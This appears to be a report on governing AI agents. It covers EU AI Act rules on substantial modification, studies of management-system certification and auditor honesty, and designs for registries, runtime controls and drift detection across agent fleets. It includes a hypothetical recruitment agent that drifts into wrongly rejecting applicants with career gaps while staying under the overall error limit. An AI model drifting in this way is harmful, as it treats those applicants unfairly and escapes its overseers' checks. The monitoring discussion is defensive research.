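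A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes such a modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, which the European Commission explains in a non-binding handbook, the Blue Guide. It treats modified software as a new product if three conditions are all met. The change must alter the software's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it must change the hazard or increase the risk, and someone must then make the modified product available or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues note that this test suits software updates, which happen at a definite moment, better than agents that change a little every day. An agent that drifts while in use may never meet the last condition, because nobody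 releases it again. Article 3(23) of the AI Act does not include that condition, so the problem is smaller under the Act than under general product law. Someone still has to decide when a gradual change became substantial.

### A recruitment agent in three versions

Suppose a software company sells the retailer an agent that ranks applicants against written job requirements and books interviews. In its conformity assessment, the company found that the agent wrongly rejected 3 per cent of qualified applicants, and it set a limit of 4 per cent.

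In the first version, the agent adapts only in foreseen ways. It looks up the requirements for each vacancy, chooses among documented tools and follows a recruiter's corrections until the session ends. Nannini and colleagues do not count such behaviour as substantial modification, provided that the company foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. If testing and risk assessment were not required, a company could write "the agent may adapt its ranking criteria" in its documentation and claim to have foreseen any change in how the agent ranks candidates.

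In the second version, the company replaces the underlying model every six months. Its conformity assessment describes the tests that each new model must pass, including the 4 per cent limit. A new model that wrongly rejects 3.5 per cent of qualified applicants passes, so its release is a planned change. If the company releases a model that wrongly rejects 6 per cent, it departs from its plan and reduces the accuracy it assessed, so the change is a substantial modification.

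Article 43(4) applies the same principle to systems that keep learning after release, by exempting changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. An agent that retrains itself on recruiters' decisions without such a plan may count as substantially modified. The same applies to an agent whose rented model changes without notice, even though the software company changed nothing itself.

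In the third version, the agent keeps notes on which applicants the recruiters chose to interview. Over nine months it comes to treat a career gap as a weakness, although the job requirements do not mention gaps. It now wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified applicants who have a gap, and still 3 per cent of the others. If a tenth of qualified applicants have a gap, the overall rate is:

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3.9\%$$

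Parents who took time off to raise children are now much more likely to lose an interview they deserved. A company that watches only the overall rate will see no reason to act, because the agent is still within the 4 per cent limit. The Act's risk management duties cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the change probably affects compliance.

| Change to the recruitment agent | Foreseen or planned | Affects compliance | Alters purpose | Substantial modification |
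|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows corrections within a session | Yes | No | No | No |
| New model, 3.5% wrong rejections | Yes | No | No | No |
| New model, 6% wrong rejections | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marks down career gaps because of its notes | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Words its invitations differently | No | No | No | No |

Article 3(23) does not specify who must make a change for it to count as a substantial modification. The software company designed the agent's memory, but the retailer's recruiters made the choices that filled it. If a court held that the retailer had made the modification, the retailer would become the provider. The better reading is probably that the software company remains responsible, because the retailer only used the agent as intended.

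The software company would normally make these judgements itself. Outside bodies assess some high-risk systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, their role is currently limited to biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in July 2026. A company that decides for itself what it foresaw has a reason to describe the foreseen behaviour broadly, since every substantial modification requires a new assessment.

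### The argument about untraceable drift

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift is untraceable cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, which are the legal requirements for high-risk systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. The provider must show that the agent meets requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and must monitor it after release.
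2. The conformity assessment covers only the range of behaviour that the provider assessed.
3. If the provider cannot trace drift, it cannot tell whether the agent is still within that range.
4. The provider therefore cannot show that the agent meets the requirements, and may not place it on the EU market.

For the third step, the company must be able to rerun the old version to tell drift from chance, as it would after an update to a rented model. To recheck a rejection in September, it would have to restore the agent's January notes, tools and instructions, which it can't do without a copy. The paper therefore recommends that providers save an agent's working state at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the conformity assessment, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and write down how they will decide whether a change is substantial.

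The conclusion follows if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the drift at all, but it is then close to true by definition, because the Act requires monitoring. It also does not show how many agents have this fault. But a provider can detect drift without being able to trace its cause. The software company could sample qualified applicants with career gaps, find that the agent wrongly rejects 12 per cent of them and suspend it, without knowing which note caused the rejections.

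CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, offers a more exact test. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from a system's logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The test does not require an explanation of every rejection, so it demands less than full knowledge of causes. But sampling alone would not meet it, because samples show how often the agent is wrong, not how it was working at the time.

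A provider can also avoid some drift by design. If the software company deletes the agent's notes after every session, no preference for unbroken careers can build up in them. The argument is therefore a good reason not to give a high-risk agent a memory that nobody records, but it does not rule out all high-risk agents.

Nannini and colleagues go further in a footnote, writing that the evaluation methods needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist in published form. If so, even a careful provider of such a system would be unable to demonstrate conformity. This fits poorly with their view that existing instruments can close the gap if providers implement them properly. It also fits poorly with their use of the Agent Stability Index, a measure based on simulated workflows, as evidence that drift is measurable. They analysed legal texts and draft standards,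 so their work cannot establish how often real agents drift beyond what their providers assessed.

The paper, dated April 2026, is wrong to say that the essential requirements "currently" bind providers. The requirements for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. Elsewhere the paper correctly says that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. Its argument is best read as a warning about what providers will have to show from December 2027.

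### The Act's duties beside ISO/IEC 42001

Four of the Act's duties bear directly on changes in behaviour, and each has a rough counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

| Duty | AI Act, for providers of high-risk systems | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | A system for meeting the Act's requirements | A system for meeting the organisation's objectives and applicable requirements |
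| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records that make the system traceable | Event logs, if the organisation selects this control |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people understand, monitor and stop the system | No heading in Annex A; the organisation decides what its risks call for |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Monitoring after release, under a plan | Monitoring by methods and at times the organisation chooses |

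CEN's draft covers logging in more detail than the international standard. It would require providers to design their systems to record events that may indicate a substantial modification. The draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, so a month in which no applicant with a career gap reaches an interview could count as one. Where harm could be irreversible, the provider would have to keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This would help rejected applicants, who may take months to notice a pattern.

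Nannini and colleagues argue that instructions in a prompt cannot guarantee that an agent will accept human oversight, so providers need limits outside the model. They add that reviewing actions afterwards may not be enough when an action is irreversible and its risk unacceptable. The software company could therefore require a recruiter to approve each rejection before the agent sends it. Approval would stop some individual mistakes but would be a poor way to detect the career-gap drift, because each rejection can look reasonable by itself. The legal scholar Fink, whom the paper cites, warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent.

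Post-market monitoring is better suited to finding such a pattern, if the plan covers the right groups of applicants. The Act originally gave the Commission power to impose a standard template for the plan. The Omnibus removed this power to give providers more flexibility, and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 instead. Until then, the software company has no official example to follow when it decides whether to track career gaps.

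### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider can demonstrate compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

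ISO/IEC 42001 has no such citation, so a certificate against it gives no presumption of conformity, however thorough the audit. This did not change when CEN adopted the text as a European standard.

Nannini and colleagues argue that following ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough to comply with the Act, because the standard manages risks to the organisation, whereas the Act protects people outside it. They overstate the contrast, since the standard also requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and society. But it lets the organisation decide which risks are acceptable, while the Act sets the requirements a provider must meet. They also quote a December 2025 newsletter on the European standards work, which states that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements.

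CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard for that purpose. They released the draft, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025 and published the final version, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal. The public draft required a provider to identify the legal requirements for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation assess risks for groups of systems.

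EN 18286 covers the quality management system, so following it does not create a presumption that the recruitment agent itself meets the requirements for accuracy or traceability. The standards for those requirements are less advanced. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives May 2027 as the publication date, although CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the set of standards by the end of 2026. The draft no longer covers transparency and human oversight, which earlier plans included. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the drafts on risk management, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias had not reached public comment.

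### Dates and guidance

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed to apply the rules only once standards and other support were available. The final Omnibus instead applies them from fixed dates, which are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

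Regulators have published little guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published none on agents or on behaviour that changes during use, and that its help desk described its views on agents as "only preliminary". In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages on how data protection law applies to agents. It confirmed that an agent's autonomy does not relieve an organisation of legal responsibility, but its guidance does not interpret "substantial modification" under the AI Act.

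Under the Omnibus, if the software company lawfully releases its recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, but nine months of accumulated notes arguably don't change the design. On that reading, an older agent could drift far from the behaviour its provider tested and remain exempt, while a competitor's new agent would have to meet every requirement from its first day.

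## Studies of whether certified management systems change practice

Companies have not held accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates long enough to leave much of a record. Research on governing AI has also produced more proposals than measurements. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (*LAAF*, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models. They found that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects, and that the field has no shared measures of how well human oversight or redress works.

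Older management standards include ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, for workplace safety. These standards set no performance levels either, so researchers have to look at outcomes such as injuries, pollution and sales to learn whether certified companies do better.

### Separating the certificate from the company

Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already differ from the rest. A well-run warehouse with few injuries can pass an audit cheaply, so it has more reason to apply. Researchers who only compare certified and uncertified warehouses will then attribute to the certificate a difference that existed before it. This selection problem can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction if customers press companies in dangerous trades to obtain certificates.

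Suppose one group of warehouses obtains certificates and another does not, and their yearly injuries per 100 workers are as follows:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Uncertified | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Afterwards the certified warehouses have a third fewer injuries than the others. But they had fewer to begin with, and injuries fell in both groups. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the uncertified group from the change in the certified group:

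$$E = (3.0 - 4.0) - (4.5 - 5.0) = -0.5$$

By this reasoning, the certified warehouses would have had 3.5 injuries per 100 workers without certification, so certification prevented about 14 per cent of those injuries.

Researchers often combine this method with propensity score matching. They estimate how likely each workplace was to seek a certificate from characteristics such as size and industry, then compare certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to seek one. Together the two methods account for lasting differences between the groups and for trends that the chosen characteristics predict, but not for other changes that coincide with certification, such as when a new manager applies for a certificate and replaces dangerous machinery in the same year.

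### Workplace safety

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, applied both methods to OHSAS 18001 in the United States. They used certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies, and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study covered roughly 300 certified establishments, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report by the certification body BSI. Establishments that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Beyond this existing difference, Viswanathan and her co-authors estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases involving a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

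A buyer comparing suppliers benefits both because certified companies were already safer before certification and because they improved afterwards, since it wants a safe supplier whatever the reason. A company deciding whether to seek a certificate should expect only the improvement.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. They used an event study, comparing each company's results after certification with the results expected without it. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one step quickly affects the next.

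Spanish evidence is less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 counted as certified. Certified firms averaged 54.3 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62.4 at the others, and 0.8 serious accidents against 1.3, but neither difference was statistically significant. Certified firms had a higher rate of fatal accidents, 0.59 against 0.05, and this difference was significant.

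The fatal accident rate is less alarming than it looks because it averages each firm's own rate. One death in a firm of five people gives that firm a rate of 200 per 1,000, and about five such deaths among the certified firms would account for the whole gap.

The mix of industries also distorts the comparison. In construction, 45 per cent of firms were certified and there were 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, 29 per cent were certified and there were 18 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. Within construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186, but the certified firms were larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents. After the researchers adjusted for broad sector and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification had no clear link to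 serious ones.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is only loosely related to safety, and that accident-prone companies seek certificates to gain legitimacy. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Certificates were more common in dangerous sectors, but this does not show that the more dangerous firms within a sector obtained them. Viswanathan and colleagues found that, among comparable American establishments, the safer ones were more likely to be certified. The Spanish survey also covers only a single point in time, so it cannot show whether accidents fell after a firm became certified. The 37 per cent of firms recorded as certified seems high, given that over half the firms had fewer than 50 workers. Some may have claimed certificates they did not hold, since the researchers checked managers' answers against outside records only where they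 could.

Smaller studies have had conflicting results. Heras-Saizarbitoria and his co-authors cite a study of 149 Spanish firms in which accident rates fell after adoption, and one of six Iranian companies, three of them certified, that found no significant effect.

### Quality and environmental standards

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Their injury rates also declined slightly, although ISO 9001 is not a safety standard. Javorcik and Sawada used matching and difference-in-differences to study Slovenian firms between 1987 and 2006. They found that certification raised sales, exports and employment. Profits also rose after a delay, but the evidence on productivity and wages was weaker.

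These benefits may not come from better products. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can bring in orders even if production doesn't change. The share of defective products would test ISO 9001 more directly, and it is the closest counterpart to the share of refunds that an agent decides wrongly.

Studies of ISO 14001 come closer to measuring whether the standard achieves its purpose. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. It describes the standard as a "green club" whose members share a good reputation that non-members cannot use. Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* reports that members also pollute less on average.

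Prakash and Potoski address selection with a treatment-effects model, which has one equation for which facilities join and another for how they perform, and allows for hidden factors that influence both. The correction is most convincing when researchers can identify something that leads a facility to join but does not itself affect pollution. Such factors are hard to find, so these results deserve less confidence than those of a randomised experiment.

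### Certificates without the procedures

A company can write procedures, pass the audit and go back to working as before, which researchers call decoupling. Ferron Vilchez (2016) argues that managers can adopt a standard symbolically instead of fully adopting or rejecting it.

Aravind and Christmann measured decoupling in 2011 by looking at how well certified facilities had implemented ISO 14001. As Ferron Vilchez explains, those with low implementation had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. Their environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of facilities without the standard. This suggests that buyers should not treat all certificates alike. It does not prove that these facilities' certificates had no effect, because a study can miss a small difference. It also does not prove that better implementation would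 have helped them, since managers who neglect their procedures may also neglect their pollution-control equipment.

Decoupling also affects how to read an average. If a share d of certified companies ignores the procedures and gains nothing, while the rest achieve an improvement E, the average improvement is:

$$\bar{E} = (1 - d)\,E$$

Suppose, for illustration, that half the certified workplaces in the American safety study ignored their procedures and had no reduction in injuries. If both halves started with equal numbers of injuries, the 20 per cent average reduction would mean a 40 per cent reduction at the workplaces that followed their procedures.

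The hypothetical retailer with 400 refund agents could decouple in much the same way. It could complete its agent registry the week before the audit and never update it, or its reviewers could approve their monthly samples without opening the orders. The log would reveal the second habit, because checking 500 decisions at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours. A reviewer who finished in 40 minutes did not check them properly.

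### Auditors whom the audited company pays

An outside auditor ought to notice a log like that, but the companies being audited usually pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, as companies also do for ISO 14001 certification.

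Gujarat already required auditors to renew their licences every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their licences for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

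The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system, which addresses selection bias because the plants did not choose their group.

| | Ordinary system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
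| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

For the repeat measurements, or backchecks, engineers from independent colleges visited plants unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers scored each auditor's accuracy on each pollutant p:

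$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{s_p}$$

Here, a is the auditor's reading, b is the backcheck reading and s is the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. A negative score means that the auditor reported less pollution than the engineers found. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their average score across water and air pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

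Under the ordinary system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. To compare the two systems, the researchers also ran backchecks at ordinary plants, without telling the auditors. Auditors under the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

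A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the reform had also lowered average pollution in the reformed group by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from being known as lenient even with backchecks. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

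### From factories to agent fleets

The Gujarat result about auditors is the most likely to apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because it concerns how audit firms are paid rather than how factories work. If the retailer can choose its certification body, it can switch to another after an unfavourable report. Assigning auditors at random would remove the threat of losing a client in this way, whatever they audit.

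Backchecks could be easier for agents than for chimneys, whose emissions change from day to day. The log of a refund stays the same, so two people can judge the same decision. Suppose an auditor examines 500 refund decisions and marks 9 as wrong, just within the retailer's 2 per cent limit. A second reviewer rechecks 100 of the 491 that the auditor passed and finds 2 more errors. At that rate, the auditor missed about 10 errors and the true error rate is near 4 per cent, although an estimate based on two errors is rough. The method works only if the log contains the facts needed to judge each decision. Certification auditors would also have to start examining individual refunds.

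The effect on pollution is less certain to carry over to AI agents. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because a regulator could use the audit reports to punish them. More truthful audits may not change how a retailer runs its agents unless customers or authorities act on the findings.

These effect sizes are a poor guide to how certification would affect agents. Safety procedures in a warehouse work largely through training, supervision and habit, and the workplace will probably have changed little by the next annual audit, whereas the retailer's agents may run on a different model by next month. But the retailer can correct all 400 agents with one change to a shared prompt or payment limit, while a safety manager has to win over every shift. Certification could therefore have a larger or smaller effect on agents than it had on warehouses. Lo and colleagues found larger gains in tightly coupled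 operations, which is a reason for some optimism because agents that pass work to one another are also tightly coupled. However, people in a factory usually have more time to step in before a fault spreads than people overseeing agents do.

Selection and decoupling are likely to affect ISO/IEC 42001 as they affected its predecessors. The first companies to be certified may be those that already test their agents well, or those whose customers insist on certification. A study modelled on the American safety research would need error rates for certified and comparable uncertified companies, before and after certification, counted using the shared measures that Chaturvedi and colleagues found missing. Certification bodies with waiting lists could audit companies in random order, so that those still waiting would serve as a comparison group. Companies would also have to start counting errors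 well before they apply, so that they have a record from before they began preparing for the audit.

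## Designs for monitoring and controlling many agents

An annual audit is too infrequent for a fleet that makes 20,000 decisions a day, so researchers have designed software that checks agents continuously. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) ties an agent's status in a registry to its test results. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the bank Barclays, proposes controls that operate while an agent is running. Together, they cover most of the life of a shoe-refund agent at the hypothetical retailer.

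### Registration and tests before release

The agent enters Kang and Wang's registry as a draft. Its record holds its model, version, tools, capabilities, test scores and last test date, with links to the versions before and after it. Kang and Wang list the owner among the details to enter at registration, but their sample record has no field for one. Prakash and colleagues do include an accountable person or unit for each agent in their registry, along with a definition of what the agent may do and an expiry date for every active agent. The retailer might record the head of shoe returns as the owner, "decide shoe refunds under the 30-day rule" as the purpose, and reading orders and paying up to €200 as the permissions.

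The agent then moves through five states:

| State | How the agent enters it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone registers it | Developers can test it, but customers cannot use it |
| Approved | It passes every test threshold | Limited trial use |
| Published | It keeps passing and a person signs it off | Full use, and other agents can find it in the registry |
| Deprecated | Its scores fall, a better version passes, or its tests are out of date | Users receive a warning to move to another agent |
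| Retired | A grace period ends and nobody uses it any more | It stops work, but its test history remains |

The thresholds include 0.90 for correctness and for accurate tool use, and 0.70 for helpfulness. A published agent must also repeat its tests at a set interval, which was seven days in the trial.

Kang and Wang tried this on six real agents that answered questions about staff records, pay and leave. They deployed three models in two ways each, all with the same four tools. Each agent received five prompts, and the tools returned invented data. Four agents reached the published state. The researchers tested the overdue-test alarm by backdating records, and they simulated demotion. They fairly describe the work as validating an architecture rather than as a benchmark. But one agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the 0.90 threshold, and they still marked it as passing. An automatic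 gate should have kept that agent in draft.

Five prompts are also too few to find most errors. If the retailer's furniture agents decide 20 per cent of requests wrongly, each has a 33 per cent chance of answering five random prompts correctly (0.8⁵). An agent with the 4 per cent date error has an 82 per cent chance. Kang and Wang put the cost of four test rounds at $2.10 per agent per month, which they call negligible. For 400 agents that is $840 a month, but using 500 prompts per round instead of five would raise it to $84,000. The retailer could avoid most of this cost by testing one agent from each of its ten product lines, if the agents in a line share the same model, prompt and tools.

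A larger test may still fail to predict how an agent behaves in use. One model in the trial, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but 0.22 in conversations of several turns, so a registry that tested only single questions would have published the model.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) gives five reasons for such gaps. An agent can act differently when it repeats the same task. Faults often arise between the model, its memory and its tools, even if each works alone. Instructions such as "escalate appropriately" have no exact right answer. Real data, services and people change in ways that a fixed test does not reproduce. The agent's behaviour can also drift after the test as its memory and model change. All five reasons apply to the refund agents, although the 30-day rule is more exact than most instructions.

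Researchers have studied the last problem least. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concern behaviour on tasks and only 14 mainly concern whether test results stay valid over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality. The retailer would do best to treat a release test as a way to reject bad agents and record a baseline.

### A risk tier and limits at runtime

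Under MI9, a risk tier determines how closely the retailer watches the agent. Staff give it a score from 0 to 3 on each of 12 capabilities, four for autonomy, four for adaptability and four for continuity, which covers memory. If A, D and C are the three totals, the Agency-Risk Index is:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{A}{12} + \frac{D}{12} + \frac{C}{12}\right)$$

The shoe-refund agent might score 5 for autonomy, because it completes several steps and escalates only unusual cases, 2 for adaptability, and 5 for continuity, because it keeps notes between requests. Its total of 12 out of 36 would give an index of 0.33, in the second of four tiers. If the retailer's engineers removed the notes, the total might fall to 8 and the index to 0.22, in the lowest tier.

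The index measures what an agent can do, but not how much harm it could cause. An agent that writes shoe descriptions could have the same score as one that pays refunds. Wang and colleagues consider possible harm later, when they choose how to respond to a problem. In their example, a possible loss below $10,000 is low and one above $100,000 is high. The refund agent can pay out at most €10,000 a day, or 50 refunds of €200. But if all 400 agents had the same fault, the possible loss would be €4 million a day, so the retailer should also assess agents that share a model or prompt as a group.

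MI9 logs three kinds of event: internal steps such as setting a goal or reading memory, actions such as a payment, and messages to people or other agents. Wang and colleagues argue that most violations begin with internal steps, which ordinary logs omit. Some agent frameworks expose these steps, while others expose little besides actions, so the retailer may be able to log less about the vendor's agents than about its own.

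The framework also reviews permissions when an agent's goal changes. If the shoe agent moved on to warranty claims, it could lose its access to payments. MI9 uses finite-state machines to check rules about the order of events. These are small programs that move between a fixed set of states when particular events occur. In the paper's example, a request for a bank transfer starts a 60-second timer, and the program reports a violation if a manager does not approve the transfer in time. The retailer could use the same design for refunds above €200, with a day for approval instead of a minute. It would have to hold each payment until a manager approved it, because reporting a missing approval would not recover the money.

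Wang and colleagues claim that late log events can make their program miss a violation but can never cause a false alarm. That is doubtful for a rule like this one, because if a manager approves a refund on time but the record of the approval arrives late, the timer runs out and the program reports a violation that did not happen.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

A payment limit does not stop an agent that starts granting too many €60 refunds when each one is below the limit. A drift detector can detect this change by comparing a recent window of activity, such as the past seven days, with a reference window. The recent window slides forward each day.

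The simplest detector is the control chart, which comes from Shewhart's work on factory production. It sets limits around the average μ of the reference window, where σ is the standard deviation and k is usually 3:

$$\mu - k\sigma \quad \text{and} \quad \mu + k\sigma$$

If the shoe agent normally grants 35 of its 50 daily requests, σ is about 3.2 and the limits are roughly 25 and 45. An agent that began to grant 40 a day would usually stay within them. Ten shoe agents together handle 500 requests, so their joint chart has limits of 64 and 76 per cent. If all ten began to grant 80 per cent of requests, the chart would show the change at once. Pooling makes a chart more sensitive to a shared fault, but it can hide a fault in one agent.

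Small, lasting changes call for a chart that adds up evidence from day to day. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, in the form that *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses for networks of agents, works like this:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta)$$

Here Z is today's value, μ₀ is the normal value and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose the share of requests the ten shoe agents grant rises from 70 to 73 per cent. With an allowance of 1.5 points and a threshold of 10, S grows by about 1.5 points a day and reaches the threshold in about a week. The ordinary chart has only a 6 per cent chance of an alarm each day, so it would take about 18 days on average. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied both kinds of chart to real data on escalator faults and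 repairs. The CUSUM chart signalled a change by the 16th observation, while the ordinary chart did not signal.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes more shifts to be missed or detected late. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced a shift into 48 test runs of clinical risk models and tried several thresholds. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but detections fell from 41 to 38 and the average detection delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 windows.

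A chart follows one number, but an agent's behaviour often shows in its mix of actions. MI9 compares two such mixes by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of each kind of tool call in the reference window, Q the share in the recent window, and M the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

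The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the shoe agent makes 100 tool calls a day and almost stops passing claims to staff:

| Tool call | Reference (P) | Recent (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pay a refund | 35% | 39% | 37% |
| Send a refusal | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pass the claim to staff | 5% | 1% | 3% |

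The two halves of the formula come to about 0.0088 and 0.0138, and their average is 0.011. This is a small number for a serious change, and about what chance would produce if the retailer compared two ordinary days of 100 calls each. If it compared two weeks instead, chance would account for only about 0.002, and the change would stand out. A retailer that set its alarm by the 0-to-1 scale instead of by ordinary variation would never notice the change.

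Counts of tool calls also miss what the agent puts into each call, such as the amount of a refund. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired continuations of a task by which tool the agent chose, what details it supplied and how it ordered its calls. It then measures separately whether the outcome changed, because the agent can arrange the same refund in different ways. *Agent Drift* bases part of its Agent Stability Index on similar comparisons of tool choice, order and settings.

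For measurements such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the old and new values together and checks whether the new ones cluster towards one end. Its main addition to these standard methods is a separate baseline for each goal. If the shoe agent handles exchanges in January and refunds the rest of the year, MI9 compares exchanges with exchanges and refunds with refunds. It accepts a new baseline only if the agent's declared goal fits its behaviour. This should prevent false alarms when the work changes, but not when an engineer legitimately changes the refund rule while the goal stays "decide refunds".

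### Faults and updates that confuse a baseline

The retailer's date error has been present since launch, so the reference window contains it. The divergence stays near zero as long as the agents keep making the same mistake.

If the engineers now correct the date, two refunds in every 100 tool calls become refusals, so payments fall from 35 to 33 per cent of calls and refusals rise from 10 to 12 per cent. The divergence is only 0.0009, but chance would typically produce about 0.00003 across the fleet's 40,000 daily calls. The detector therefore raises its first alarm on the day the agents start to follow the rule. Keeping a separate baseline for each goal would not prevent this alarm, because the goal did not change.

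The retailer can avoid such alarms by recording approved updates in the registry and starting a new baseline after each one. Before starting each baseline, it has to check a sample against the rule, or it could accept a faulty update as normal.

Gradual change also makes it hard to decide whether the baseline should move. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to learn to stay accurate. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about this ordinary learning, most of which were avoided by a chart whose baseline moved with the last 200 steps.

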